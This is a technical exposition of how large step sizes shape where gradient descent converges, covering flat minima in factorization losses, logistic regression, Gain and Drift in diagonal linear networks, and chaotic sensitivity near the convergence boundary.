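| Step size | Oscillation across the surface | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| η < 2/λ* | May grow at first, then dies out exponentially | Converges to a minimizer that is generally not one of the flattest |
| η = 2/λ* | Shrinks like 1/√t after t steps | Converges slowly to one of the flattest minimizers |
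| η slightly above 2/λ* | Settles at a size proportional to √(ηλ* − 2) | Alternates between two points around a flat minimum and does not converge |

The total drift depends on the sum of a² over all steps. If a decays exponentially, the sum is finite and the drift stops early. If a shrinks like 1/√t, then a² shrinks like 1/t, whose sum grows without limit, and the drift continues until it reaches a flat minimum. In the two-factor model with y = 1, λ* is 2 and the boundary is at η = 1. When η is below 1, large steps lead to a flatter minimum than small steps would, but not to the flattest one.

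Only one constant step size makes gradient descent converge to the flattest minima in general, and using it requires knowing λ* in advance. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) instead computes η at each iteration from the current loss and gradient to favour flatter minima.

MacDonald and Vidal's theorems need several assumptions about the surface:

- The model can fit the data exactly, and the derivatives of its outputs are linearly independent at every exact fit, so the minimizers form a smooth surface.
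- Near the flat minima the largest Hessian eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second, and λ curves upwards in every direction along the surface that leads away from them.
- A run displaced slightly from a flat minimum in the steepest direction stays on that line.
- A combination of third and fourth derivatives of the loss is positive at the flat minima, which keeps the oscillation bounded, and its first derivative is zero there.

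They verify all of these for products of two or more matrices when every layer is at least as wide as the output, the target matrix has full rank, and its largest singular value is unique.

In the matrix case, flat minima need not be balanced. Suppose two diagonal 2 × 2 matrices must multiply to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Factoring the 4 into 2 and 2 gives a sharpness of 8, the lowest possible. The 1 can then be factored as 1 × 1 or 1.9 × 0.526 without changing the sharpness, because the factors of the 4 alone determine the largest Hessian eigenvalue. A drift that lowers the sharpness balances the factors of the larger entry but can leave those of the smaller entry unbalanced.

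All three outcomes also require the run to start close enough to the flat minima, with some displacement in the steepest direction. MacDonald, Min and colleagues saw no reason to think that standard initializations meet these conditions, though they conjectured that early training brings the parameters near the surface. MacDonald and Vidal believe that their results describe at most the last stage of large-step training, after the run has found the flat minima.

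### Beyond squared error

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves convergence for losses of the form l(uv), where l is a function of one variable with a minimum at z. The key condition is that

3 l‴(z)² − l⁗(z) l″(z) > 0,

which Gan calls product-stability. It is the condition from the previous section under which gradient descent on l alone settles into a two-point cycle just above the threshold. Splitting the variable into two factors turns that cycle into convergence. The imbalance identity still holds, with l′(uv) in place of r, so continued oscillation keeps shrinking the imbalance. The sharpness falls with it until it passes below 2/η, and then the oscillation dies out.

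If the initial sharpness is slightly, but far enough, above the threshold, the final sharpness is just below 2/η. For (u²v² − 1)², a model of a four-layer network with two pairs of equal weights, Gan's formula gives a final sharpness of about 2/η − 8η, or 199.92 when η = 0.01. The theorem also covers binary cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, if the labels are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so that a finite minimizer exists.

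It does not cover ½(uv − y)². The third and fourth derivatives of ½(z − y)² are zero, so its product-stability is zero, and gradient descent on this loss can end far below the threshold. How much flatter a minimum large steps reach therefore depends on the shape of the loss, even when the parameters enter only through the product uv.

Gan's theorem requires a small η and a start close to a minimizer whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. When η is small, such a minimizer is very sharp, so one factor is much larger than the other. MacDonald and Vidal's theorems instead apply near the balanced points. For squared error, Wang and colleagues' theorem covers starts almost anywhere on the plane, but only when η is at most 1/(3|y|), a third of the value at which even the flattest minimizer loses stability.

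## Linear predictors: when the step size changes the chosen solution

A linear predictor multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds the results. In least squares, the starting point alone determines which coefficients gradient descent reaches. With the logistic loss, the final direction of the coefficient vector doesn't depend on the step size either, provided a plane separates the two classes. The step size does affect the solution when each coefficient is written as a product of two weights, but published results disagree about whether larger steps then lead to simpler predictors.

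### Logistic regression with large steps

Logistic regression sorts examples into two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, according to the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Its loss is

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)).

The data are separable if some w classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up that w drives the loss towards zero, so no finite w minimizes it. Under gradient descent, w grows without bound. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for small steps, its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose dividing plane is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

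Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for every constant step size η. After t steps the loss is at most a constant divided by t. The component of w along the maximum-margin direction grows at least like log t, while the perpendicular component stays bounded, so the angle between w and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t. The perpendicular component converges to a vector that does not depend on η.

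Two examples show why. The inputs are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), both with label +1, so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). The classical guarantee that the loss falls at every step requires η < 4. With η = 10 and a start at (0, 1), the second coordinate jumps to −3.6, then to 5.8, then to −4.1, and the loss rises from 1.6 to 5.0 in the first two steps. Both examples also increase the first coordinate, by about 2 per step. As it grows, the gradient shrinks and so do the jumps. After 12 steps, w is about (18.0, 0.18) and the loss is 0.055.

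With the logistic loss, the jumps cannot grow without limit because a misclassified example contributes at most its own length to the gradient, however wrong the prediction is. The exponential loss, exp(−y⟨w, x⟩), puts no such limit on an example's contribution. With small steps it leads to the same direction as the logistic loss, but Wu, Braverman and Lee prove that on these two examples, from the same start and with any η of at least 4, the exponential loss goes to infinity and the second coordinate changes sign at every step.

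Their theorem for the logistic loss also requires the support vectors, the examples nearest the dividing plane, to span the same space as the whole dataset and to each have positive weight in the formula for the maximum-margin solution. They conjecture that these conditions are unnecessary. In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) find that when the support vectors do not span the data, large steps can amplify deviations from the maximum-margin direction, and these deviations persist at any finite time. The angle to that direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A trained classifier can therefore still depend on the step size, even though the limiting direction does not.

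Two papers from October 2026 settle much of the question of how long the loss oscillates. The earlier general bound grew in proportion to η. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) reduces it to a power of log η, with an exponent that depends on the margin and the rank of the data. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) shows that, for n examples in d dimensions with a small enough margin, the worst-case duration has exact order (log η) to the power min(n, d) − 2. This disproves a conjecture that the duration is independent of η in every dimension. With three examples in three dimensions, squaring a large η roughly doubles the worst-case duration. An example that contributes almost nothing to the gradient can become influential again, and in the worst case this happens about log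 η times.

If no plane through the origin separates the classes and the inputs span the space, the loss has one finite minimizer, with sharpness λ. For η < 2/λ, gradient descent converges from nearby starts, but *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can cycle from distant ones. With a single feature, η ≤ 1/λ guarantees convergence from every start, and for any larger η up to 2/λ, Meng and colleagues construct a dataset with a cycle. With more features, such datasets exist even when η is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2/λ. The constructions use very large examples, which, as *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) explains, act as outliers that contribute to the gradient only for some values of w. On two standard datasets, with 1,024 random starts per step size, Meng and colleagues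 saw cycles only at step sizes of about 2/λ or more.

As the step size increases beyond 2/λ, the cycles repeatedly double in length and eventually give way to chaos. On a synthetic dataset with η = 35, gradient descent reached a cycle of length 2 when every coordinate started at 100, and one of length 8 when every coordinate started at 0.001. The starting point therefore affects the long-run behaviour here, but it doesn't select among minimizers.

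### Diagonal linear networks

In a diagonal linear network, the predictor's coefficients are β = u ⊙ v, where ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and the training data constrain these products jointly. With squared error and fewer examples than features, many β fit the data exactly. The usual initialization sets every entry of u to √2α and every entry of v to zero, so all coefficients start at zero and α controls the size of the initial weights.

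Under gradient flow, β changes at the rate −(u² + v²) ⊙ ∇L(β), so a coefficient grows faster the larger its weights already are. When the weights start small, the coefficients with the strongest gradients fit the data before the others have grown much. When the weights start large, u² + v² hardly changes, and training resembles ordinary least squares.

Woodworth and colleagues made this precise in 2020. As Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) restate the result in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, gradient flow ends at the exact solution that minimizes

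ψ(β) = ½ Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²) − √(βᵢ² + α⁴) + α²].

For large α this is roughly proportional to the squared length of β, and for small α to the sum of the absolute values |βᵢ|. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the change as a transition between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm tends to produce sparse solutions, with few nonzero coefficients. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that gradient flow on deep diagonal networks favours the sparse solution if the inputs satisfy the null space property.

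For the earlier regression example with input (1, 2) and target 1, the rule gives (0.197, 0.401) at α = 1, close to the shortest solution (0.2, 0.4). At α = 0.1 it gives (0.048, 0.476), and at α = 0.01 it gives (0.005, 0.4975), close to the sparse solution (0, 0.5).

### Gain and Drift

Finite steps change this rule in two ways. Let z = η∇L(β), with one entry for each coefficient. In each coordinate, a step of gradient descent gives

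new (u + v) = (1 − z)(u + v)

new (u − v) = (1 + z)(u − v).

The product of these two quantities is the imbalance u² − v², which each step multiplies by 1 − z². Gradient flow keeps the imbalance at 2α², and that is how α enters ψ. Gradient descent instead replaces α² by α² exp(−Gain) in each coordinate, where

Gain = Σ −log|1 − z²|

and the sum runs over all steps. Even and colleagues introduced this quantity and call the result an effective initialization.

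The ratio of u + v to u − v determines how large the coefficient is relative to the imbalance. The logarithm of this ratio falls by log|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| at each step, which is 2z plus a remainder. Summed over the run, the 2z terms form a combination of the training inputs, so by the row-space argument for least squares they cannot favour one exact solution over another. The remainder can, and Sanyal and colleagues call its sum the Drift:

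Drift = Σ (log|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z).

If gradient descent converges to an exact solution and these sums are finite, it ends at the exact solution that minimizes ψ, with the effective initialization, plus ½ Σᵢ Driftᵢ βᵢ. For small α the quantity to minimize is approximately

Σᵢ [(log(1/α) + ½ Gainᵢ)|βᵢ| + ½ Driftᵢ βᵢ].

Gain in a coordinate increases the penalty on its coefficient, and equal Gain in every coordinate has the same effect as a smaller α. Growing a positive coefficient from zero requires negative values of z. When |z| < 1, these values produce negative Drift and reduce the penalty on that coefficient.

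A step at z = 0.5 adds about 0.288 to the Gain and 0.099 to the Drift. A step at z = −0.5 adds the same amount to the Gain but subtracts 0.099 from the Drift. Together, the two steps raise the Gain by 0.575 and leave the Drift unchanged, which is why only the Gain keeps growing while a run bounces across a valley. At small z, the Gain grows like z² and the Drift like ⅔z³, so the Drift is only a fifteenth of the Gain at z = 0.1. At z = 0.93, it is about three quarters of the Gain.

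### Do larger steps help sparsity?

Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022) show in *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* that large steps can produce sparse solutions even from initializations where gradient flow would favour short solutions. They prove that this leads to good generalization in sparse regression. Their argument uses stability and requires non-centred data, meaning features whose average over the training inputs is not zero.

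A short calculation shows why the averages matter. If μⱼ is the average of feature j, the sharpness at an exact solution is at least Σⱼ μⱼ²(uⱼ² + vⱼ²), which is at least 2 Σⱼ μⱼ²|βⱼ|. A stable solution must therefore satisfy

Σⱼ μⱼ²|βⱼ| ≤ 1/η.

This limits a weighted ℓ1 norm, and the limit tightens as η grows. For centred data, every μⱼ is zero and the limit disappears.

Even and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for full-batch gradient descent. They generated 20 examples with 30 centred random features, only 3 of which affected the target, and trained from α = 0.1. Larger steps raised the test error of gradient descent and lowered that of SGD with one example per step. They attribute the difference to how the Gain is distributed over the coordinates. At the start, the full-batch gradient is largest for the three features that affect the target, so their coefficients receive most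 of the Gain and are penalised most heavily. The squared single-example gradients have similar averages in every coordinate, so SGD spreads the Gain evenly and behaves as if α were smaller.

The conflict comes partly from the different initializations. If α is large, Gain shrinks the effective initialization and can move training out of the regime that favours short solutions. If α is small, gradient flow is already close to the sparse solution, and uneven Gain can only move it further away. Even and colleagues also left out the term that becomes the Drift, because they could show it is negligible under their bound on the step size. That bound excludes the largest step sizes at which gradient descent still converges.

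Sanyal and colleagues examine these larger steps on a small problem with two inputs, (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), that both have target B. The sparse solution is (0, 0, B), and a denser one is (B/√2, B/√2, 0). For B = 3.1, their run with η = 0.3 ended closer to the sparse solution, while the run with η = 0.4 oscillated and put more weight on the first two coefficients.

The stability threshold explains much of this contrast. The sharpness is at least 6.2 at the sparse solution and 4.4 at the dense one. With η = 0.4 the threshold is 5, so the sparse solution is unstable, and a stable solution between the two has a third coefficient of at most 1.05. With η = 0.3 the threshold is 6.7 and stability rules out neither solution. There the Drift makes a large difference. From α = 0.04, gradient descent accumulates a Gain of 9.96 and a Drift of −6.84 in the third coordinate, against 3.07 and −1.34 in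 each of the others. Putting these sums into the rule gives:

| Terms included | Price of sparse solution, divided by B | Price of dense solution, divided by B | Solution the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (gradient flow) | 3.22 | 4.55 | (0.25, 0.25, 2.74) |
| Gain only | 8.20 | 6.73 | (2.05, 2.05, 0.19) |
| Gain and Drift (gradient descent) | 4.78 | 5.78 | (0.39, 0.39, 2.55) |

The Gain by itself would make the dense solution cheaper. The Drift reverses the order, though gradient flow remains the sparsest of the three.

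The Gain and the Drift can also swap roles. A step shrinks the Gain when |z| exceeds √2. With η = 0.1 and B = 16, the third coordinate starts at z = −1.6. At first the Gain favours the sparse solution and the Drift favours the dense one, but this reverses once |z| in that coordinate falls below 1.

Sanyal and colleagues also bound the ℓ1 distance between the endpoint and a sparse solution β*. Let S be the set of coordinates where β* is not zero. Suppose that any change to the coefficients that leaves the training predictions alone is, within S, at most c times as large as outside it, in ℓ1 norm. Then the distance is at most

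(1 + c) A sinh(cR + D),

where A is the sum of the effective initializations outside S and D is the largest absolute Drift there. R is the largest absolute value, within S, of arcsinh(β*/a) + Drift, where a is the effective initialization. Gain within S raises R, and Drift of the opposite sign to β* lowers it. For the run with η = 0.3 the bound is 1.5 and the actual distance is 1.3. Without the Drift, the same formula would give about 50.

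A larger experiment used 48 examples and 768 features, 4 of them relevant. The step size η was 0.35 for the first 500 passes through the data and 0.05 afterwards. The rule with both terms reached the same endpoint as gradient descent, while dropping the Drift gave a much denser solution. Gradient flow again gave the sparsest solution. This supports the finding by Even and colleagues that large full-batch steps reduce sparsity when α is small, but they reduce it much less than the Gain alone would suggest.

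Sanyal and colleagues tested whether uneven Gain causes the damage by changing the update so that coordinates with larger gradients receive less Gain. The modified algorithm recovered the sparse solution much better than gradient descent or SGD at the same step sizes, but their proof that it converges covers only small steps. They also tracked analogues of Gain and Drift in an image-recognition transformer, where the Drift levelled off earlier than the Gain. They call this result only suggestive, because the optimizer was not ordinary gradient descent and their measure ignored part of how the weight matrices change.

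### A rule that needs the whole run

*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves that gradient descent and SGD converge on diagonal networks with any number of layers if the steps are small enough. The endpoint solves a problem related to weighted ℓ1 minimization, as under gradient flow, but with a perturbed initialization. The perturbation vanishes as the step size η goes to zero, and the error bound is proportional to η. An earlier result for deep networks needed exponentially small steps.

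The perturbation, like Gain and Drift in the two-layer case, depends on every iterate. Computing these quantities takes the same gradients as training the network, and the endpoint is already known once the sums are complete. The rule therefore characterizes the endpoint but does not predict it from the starting point alone.

Even and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but argue that the rule is still useful, because one can analyse how the step size and batch size affect the Gain. In their experiments, the first few steps largely determined how the Gain was distributed across the coordinates. This also holds for the run with η = 0.3 above, where the first six steps contribute 98 percent of the Gain in the third coordinate. The early gradients predict this distribution less well when a run oscillates for hundreds of steps, because the Gain keeps accumulating.

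## Near the largest convergent step: proof that the endpoint becomes unpredictable

For diagonal networks, the rule that identifies the endpoint needs sums over the whole run. Liang and Montúfar study the factorization loss ½(uᵀv − y)², where u and v are vectors of the same length, or single numbers as in the earlier examples. They prove that near the convergence boundary, no simple rule predicts a property of the endpoint, such as its balance or flatness, from the starting point. Their proof reduces the whole run to two numbers, and on the boundary to one, which shows why such rules fail.

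### The largest step that converges

Write S = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² and r = uᵀv − y for the values at the start. From almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimizer if η is below

η* = min{ 1/|y|, 8 / (S + √(S² − 16yr)) },

and it does not converge to any minimizer if η is above η*. The first term is the step size above which even the flattest minimizers are unstable. The second term depends on the start.

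For y = 1 and the start (3, 0.5), S is 9.25 and r is 0.5. The square root is about 8.807, so η* ≈ 8/18.057 ≈ 0.443. Wang and colleagues' earlier sufficient condition guarantees convergence only up to about 0.302. Dividing 2 by the initial sharpness, 9.44, gives 0.212.

With η = 0.4, just below the limit, the residual takes the values 0.5, −1.29, 2.98, −3.37, −0.40 and 0.002, and the run settles near (−1.57, −0.64), where the sharpness is 2.86. With η = 0.5, above the limit, the residual takes the values 0.5, −1.72, 4.91, 11.0 and 230, and the run diverges.

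If we instead fix η below 1/|y|, the starts for which η is less than the second term fill an ellipsoid, which for y = 0 is the ball S < 4/η. The ellipsoid's surface is the convergence boundary, and a start lies close to it exactly when η is close to the second term. It is hard to predict where a run converges, but easy to predict whether a typical run converges, because the surface is smooth. With weight decay, even whether it converges becomes difficult to predict.

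### Two numbers that determine the run

Let

z = η(uᵀv − y), w = η(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), μ = ηy.

So z is the residual and w the squared norm, both scaled by the step size. A step of gradient descent replaces u with u − zv and v with v − zu. The new inner product is therefore uᵀv − z(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) + z²uᵀv. Multiplying by η and using ηuᵀv = z + μ gives

new z = z(1 − w + z² + μz).

The same substitution in the squared norms gives

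new w = (1 + z²)w − 4z(z + μ).

The individual entries of u and v no longer appear, so two starts with the same z and w have the same residuals and squared norms at every step, however many entries the vectors have.

The minimizers are the points with z = 0. The sharpness there is w/η, so the stability threshold is w = 2.

In these coordinates the surface of the ellipsoid is the line w = μz + 4. Let g = 4 + μz − w be the gap between a run and this line, positive on the inside. Substituting the two updates gives

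new g = (1 + μz + z²)g.

The factor in brackets is always positive when |μ| < 1, so a run never crosses between inside and outside. To show that inside runs converge, Liang and Montúfar track S + √(S² − 16yr), which appears in the denominator of their formula. This quantity never rises during an inside run and never falls during an outside run. Almost every inside run ends at a minimizer. An outside run diverges unless one of its steps lands exactly on a minimizer.

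### Angle tripling on the boundary

A run that starts exactly on the line w = μz + 4 stays there. Putting this value of w into the update for z cancels every term that contains μ and leaves

z → z³ − 3z, with z between −2 and 2.

The target and the step size no longer appear, so the motion along the boundary is the same for every factorization problem of this type with η|y| < 1.

This map has an exact solution. If z = 2cos φ, then z³ − 3z = 8cos³φ − 6cos φ = 2cos 3φ, so each step triples the angle and any error in it. An error of 10⁻⁸ reaches order one in about 17 steps, since 3¹⁷ is about 1.3 × 10⁸. Specifying the start to one more decimal place delays this by only about two steps.

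Each step acts on the interval from −2 to 2 as if it were a strip of rubber, stretching it unevenly to three times its length and folding it twice so that it fits back into the same interval. The pieces from −2 to −1, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 2 each end up covering the whole interval, so three different values of z lead to each typical value. For instance, 0 comes from 0, √3 and −√3. Stretching pulls neighbouring starts apart, while folding keeps the motion bounded and puts distant starts on top of each other. After enough steps, any short piece of the strip therefore covers all of it.

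Similarly, Liang and Montúfar show that every point in the plane around the boundary has exactly three predecessors, one with z < −1, one with z > 1 and one in between.

A random start has probability zero of lying exactly on the boundary. From a typical start inside the boundary, the run follows the boundary for a while and then leaves, and the initial size of the gap g determines how long this takes. For y = 0, each step multiplies g by 1 + z², which for a typical angle averages out to a factor of about 2.6. With an initial gap of 10⁻⁷, the run stays near the boundary for about 17 steps, long enough for an error of 10⁻⁸ to change the endpoint substantially. With an initial gap of 0.1, it leaves after two or three steps.

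So for a typical start strictly inside the ellipsoid, a precise enough measurement of the start determines the endpoint. The required precision increases without limit as the start approaches the boundary.

### What the theorem says about endpoints

Fix η with η|y| < 1 and take any point on the surface of the ellipsoid. Theorem 1 states that every ball around that point, however small, contains:

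- for each γ ≥ √(2|y|), which is the smallest norm a minimizer can have, a start that converges to a global minimizer of norm γ;
- a start that converges to a global minimizer whose imbalance, the size of the matrix uuᵀ − vvᵀ, exceeds any bound chosen in advance;
- a start that converges to the origin, which for y ≠ 0 is a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss still falls in some directions.

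Since the sharpness at a minimizer is the squared norm, the first item also covers every possible sharpness, including values far above 2/η.

Many of these starts are exceptional in the sense of the stability theorems, because the starts that end at sharpness above 2/η have zero total volume, as do those that converge to the saddle. Rounding errors would also push a run off such a path. Typical starts near the boundary end at sharpness below 2/η, and a second theorem, covered in the next section, shows that they reach every part of that range with positive probability.

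The proof works backwards from the endpoint. Take y = 0 and η = 1, where the threshold is 2, and let the target be the minimizer (10, 0), which has sharpness 100. In the new coordinates, the target is (z, w) = (0, 100). Choosing the predecessor with z < −1 each time gives (−3.32, 12), then (−2.37, 5.21), then (−2.09, 4.23). The sequence approaches the boundary point (−2, 4).

Every piece of the boundary, however short, contains a point that angle tripling eventually carries to z = −2, because the angles that get there in n steps are only 2π/3ⁿ apart. Some starting point right beside it follows almost the same path to the neighbourhood of (−2, 4), lands exactly on one of the points in the backward sequence, and goes from there to sharpness 100. The same argument works for any other target.

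This sensitivity comes from the second term of the critical-step formula. If 1/|y| is the smaller term, η can be just below the critical value while the start is well inside the ellipsoid, and the theorem does not imply that the endpoint is unpredictable. For y = 1 and η slightly below 1, *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives an approximate formula for the final sharpness of runs that begin beside a slightly unstable minimizer. In Hofmann's simulations, the final sharpness approaches the formula's value as η approaches 1.

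### Counting trajectories

The last part of Theorem 1 is about the complexity of the trajectories, as measured by topological entropy. We call two runs distinguishable if they are more than ε apart at some point during their first N steps. Topological entropy is the exponential rate at which the largest possible number of pairwise distinguishable runs grows with N, in the limit of small ε. If every step brought runs closer together, this number would not grow with N.

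For gradient descent on the factorization loss, the entropy is at least log 3, so the count grows at least roughly like 3ᴺ. The 3 comes from the three pieces of the strip. Each piece covers the whole interval after one step, so a run on the boundary can visit the pieces in any order, which allows 3ᴺ different itineraries in N steps.

An itinerary that repeats after k steps gives a value of z that returns after k steps, but the parameters u and v may return with their signs reversed. For example, with y = 0 and η = 1, z stays at −2 while (u, v) alternates between (√2, −√2) and (−√2, √2). Liang and Montúfar construct periodic orbits of every length by choosing itineraries for which u and v also return to their original signs.

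Both results concern behavior on the boundary itself, where the cycles repel nearby runs, so they do not imply that ordinary training settles into a cycle of length 7 or that a typical run keeps moving chaotically. The sensitivity result is more informative about implicit bias because it concerns runs that converge.

### Two nearby starts, step by step

The following hand calculation, which is not from the paper, applies the map to two starts with y = 0 and η = 1, for which the convergence boundary is w = 4. Both starts have w = 3.9, but z is 1.5 for the first and 1.52 for the second. Their parameters are about (1.788, 0.839) and (1.781, 0.854).

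| Step | z, first start | w, first start | z, second start | w, second start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 3.900 | 1.520 | 3.900 |
| 1 | −0.975 | 3.675 | −0.896 | 3.669 |
| 2 | 1.681 | 3.366 | 1.672 | 3.403 |
| 3 | 0.774 | 1.574 | 0.657 | 1.734 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.119 | −0.199 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.118 | −0.056 | 0.628 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.62 |

The first run ends near (0.34, 0) and the second near (0.78, 0). The runs started 0.016 apart, but the sharpness at their minimizers differs by a factor of more than five.

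The imbalances of the two runs separate in the second step. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − z², the factor from the section on factorization problems. In the second step, this factor is 0.05 for the first run and 0.20 for the second. The first run loses almost all of its imbalance because its z happens to be close to −1, where the factor is zero.

### Why balancing fails

The factor 1 − z² also explains why the preference for balanced solutions breaks down. A step enlarges the imbalance whenever |z| exceeds √2, and Hofmann gives the same limit.

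For y = 0, |z| ≤ w/2 because the inner product of u and v is at most S/2 in absolute value. Also, w never rises in a run that starts inside the boundary. So if ηS starts below 2√2, |z| stays below √2 and no step enlarges the imbalance. This guarantee covers all step sizes up to about 71 percent of the critical one, 4/S.

Above that level, a run can end less balanced than it began. For example, with y = 0 and η = 1, the start (1.5, 1) has z = 1.5, and η is 81 percent of the critical step size. A single step leads to the minimizer (0, −1.25) and changes the imbalance from 1.25 to −1.56. Gradient descent therefore ends at a sharper and less balanced solution, with sharpness 1.56, than gradient flow, which would have kept the imbalance at 1.25 and ended at sharpness 1.25. The minimizer that gradient descent reaches is stable, so all starts close enough to (1.5, 1) behave in nearly the same way.

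On the boundary, the two effects cancel on average. A typical angle visits all parts of the circle equally often, so |z| exceeds √2 in half of the steps, and the logarithm of |1 − z²| averages exactly zero. The imbalance therefore fluctuates without a trend, and its final size depends on when the run leaves the boundary and on the last few values of z. The imbalance fell overall for both starts in the table, but by very different amounts.

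Gradient flow preserves the imbalance, but Liang and Montúfar prove that for scalar u and v and η|y| < 1, gradient descent preserves no continuous function of the parameters except constants. This again follows from sensitivity to the starting point. Given any two points in the plane, runs that start arbitrarily close to a single boundary point can reach each of them, so a continuous conserved function must take the same value at both.

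When u and v are vectors, part of the endpoint is still predictable. Each step multiplies u + v by the number 1 − z and u − v by 1 + z, so u + v and u − v keep their directions, up to a change of sign. Together with the condition uᵀv = y, this leaves only one length and two signs unknown at the endpoint. If u and v have ten entries each, the 20-dimensional starting point therefore determines almost everything about the final parameters except their norm, sharpness and imbalance, which are the quantities that implicit bias usually concerns. The phrase "no simple implicit biases" in the paper's abstract refers to those three.

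### From vectors to matrices

The result carries over to the matrix loss ½‖UᵀV − Y‖² for special initializations. After a rotation of U and V, we can take Y to be diagonal. Suppose that any two columns with different indices are orthogonal, whether they come from the same matrix or one from each. Multiples of the identity matrix, a common choice in theoretical work, have this property. Gradient descent then preserves the orthogonality, and the i-th columns of U and V follow their own scalar problem, whose target is the i-th diagonal entry of Y.

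The critical step size for the matrices is the smallest of the scalar critical step sizes, so a single badly placed pair of columns can determine it. If η is also below 1 divided by the largest singular value of Y, the statements about sensitivity, entropy and periodic orbits hold for starting points of this kind.

However, a random start almost never has orthogonal columns, and Liang and Montúfar do not determine whether nearby runs approach the orthogonal set or move away from it. Hofmann studies a related question for a target with two singular values s₁ > s₂, using a step size at which the larger component alternates between two values and the smaller one has converged. Small misalignments then shrink to zero if and only if η(s₁ + s₂) < 2. Here ηs₁ is above 1 and training does not converge, so the result does not settle what happens to convergent runs.

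For general starting points, the evidence comes from simulation. Liang and Montúfar factorized 4 × 4 diagonal targets with two 5 × 4 matrices. They took four random planes of starting points and coloured each point by its final squared norm. In all four planes, the final norm varied erratically near the convergence boundary. The boundary was also no longer smooth, which suggests that the exact formula for η* does not extend in any simple way beyond the orthogonal starting points.

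### A covering map for polynomial networks

To see how widely the folding mechanism might apply, Liang and Montúfar consider networks of any depth and width with polynomial activation functions and a polynomial loss. They prove that, for all but finitely many step sizes, removing a certain set of zero volume from the parameter space leaves pieces on each of which the gradient descent update is a covering map. This means that each point in the image of a piece has a small patch around it whose predecessors in that piece form one or more separate copies of the patch, and the update maps each copy onto the patch one-to-one and continuously in both directions.

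The update can fail to be locally invertible only where the determinant of its derivative is zero. For a polynomial network, this determinant is a polynomial in the parameters. At the origin it equals the determinant of I − ηH, where H is the Hessian there, and this is zero for only finitely many η. For every other η, the polynomial is not identically zero, so its zeros have zero volume. The proof excludes these zeros, along with other points where they, or runs that diverge to infinity, could cause problems.

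This result is far from a proof of chaos in networks. The mechanism above requires a region that the update stretches over itself several times and that contains the boundary of a basin of attraction. The theorem establishes neither condition. It even applies to least-squares regression, where the update is linear and, for all but finitely many η, one-to-one. The covering then has a single sheet, so the update does not fold the space, and the endpoint is as predictable as the first section described. The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks, because their activation function is not a polynomial.

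### Earlier proofs of chaos

Chaos in gradient descent had already been proved for losses of one variable. Kong and Tao proved it for losses that combine a large-scale shape with fine ripples. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues, 2026) describes this chaos as a way to escape local minima without the noise of stochastic gradients.

A closer relative is the cubic map that Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, analyse:

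z → z(z² + (a − 2)z + 1 − 2a).

It describes gradient descent in two models when the training inputs are orthogonal: phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from the magnitudes of measurements, and a two-layer network with quadratic activations. The parameter a is proportional to the step size. For almost every starting point in the interval studied, the error converges to zero for a up to 1. It shrinks at every step for a up to 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.83, and increases temporarily along the way for larger a. As a increases from 1 to 2, the runs stay bounded but don't converge, and their behavior is first periodic, then chaotic. For a > 2, they diverge.

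At a = 2, the edge of divergence, the map is z³ − 3z, the same angle-tripling map that appears on the convergence boundary of the factorization problem. Hofmann derives it from the loss ¼(x² − 1)² and traces the whole sequence of phases to cubic maps that mathematicians had studied long before.

On the line u = v, we have w = 2(z + μ), and the two-variable map of Liang and Montúfar becomes exactly the cubic map with a = μ. The one-variable results therefore describe perfectly balanced starts. All minimizers on that line have the same sharpness, 2|y|, so which one a run reaches does not affect how flat the solution is. Chaos on the line also requires η|y| > 1, where typical runs no longer converge to a minimizer, whereas in the full factorization problem the sensitivity appears at η|y| < 1, among runs that do converge.

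Chen and colleagues also prove a different kind of chaos, in the sense of Li and Yorke, which requires cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose runs repeatedly come together and separate again. That set can have zero volume. This happens if the map has a stable cycle at some a in the chaotic phase, since their theorem shows that almost every starting point then settles into a periodic pattern.

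## Where nearby starts end up, and why the spread is uneven

The starts that lead to minimizers above the stability threshold have zero volume, but excluding them does not make the endpoint predictable. Theorem 2 of Liang and Montúfar considers random starts for the loss ½(uᵀv − y)² with η|y| < 1. For any open range of sharpness between 2|y| (the smallest possible value) and 2/η, every region around a point on the convergence boundary, however small, contains a positive volume of starts that converge to minimizers in that range. The printed theorem refers to the norm of the solution, but its proof and the accompanying simulation use the squared norm, which equals the sharpness at a minimizer.

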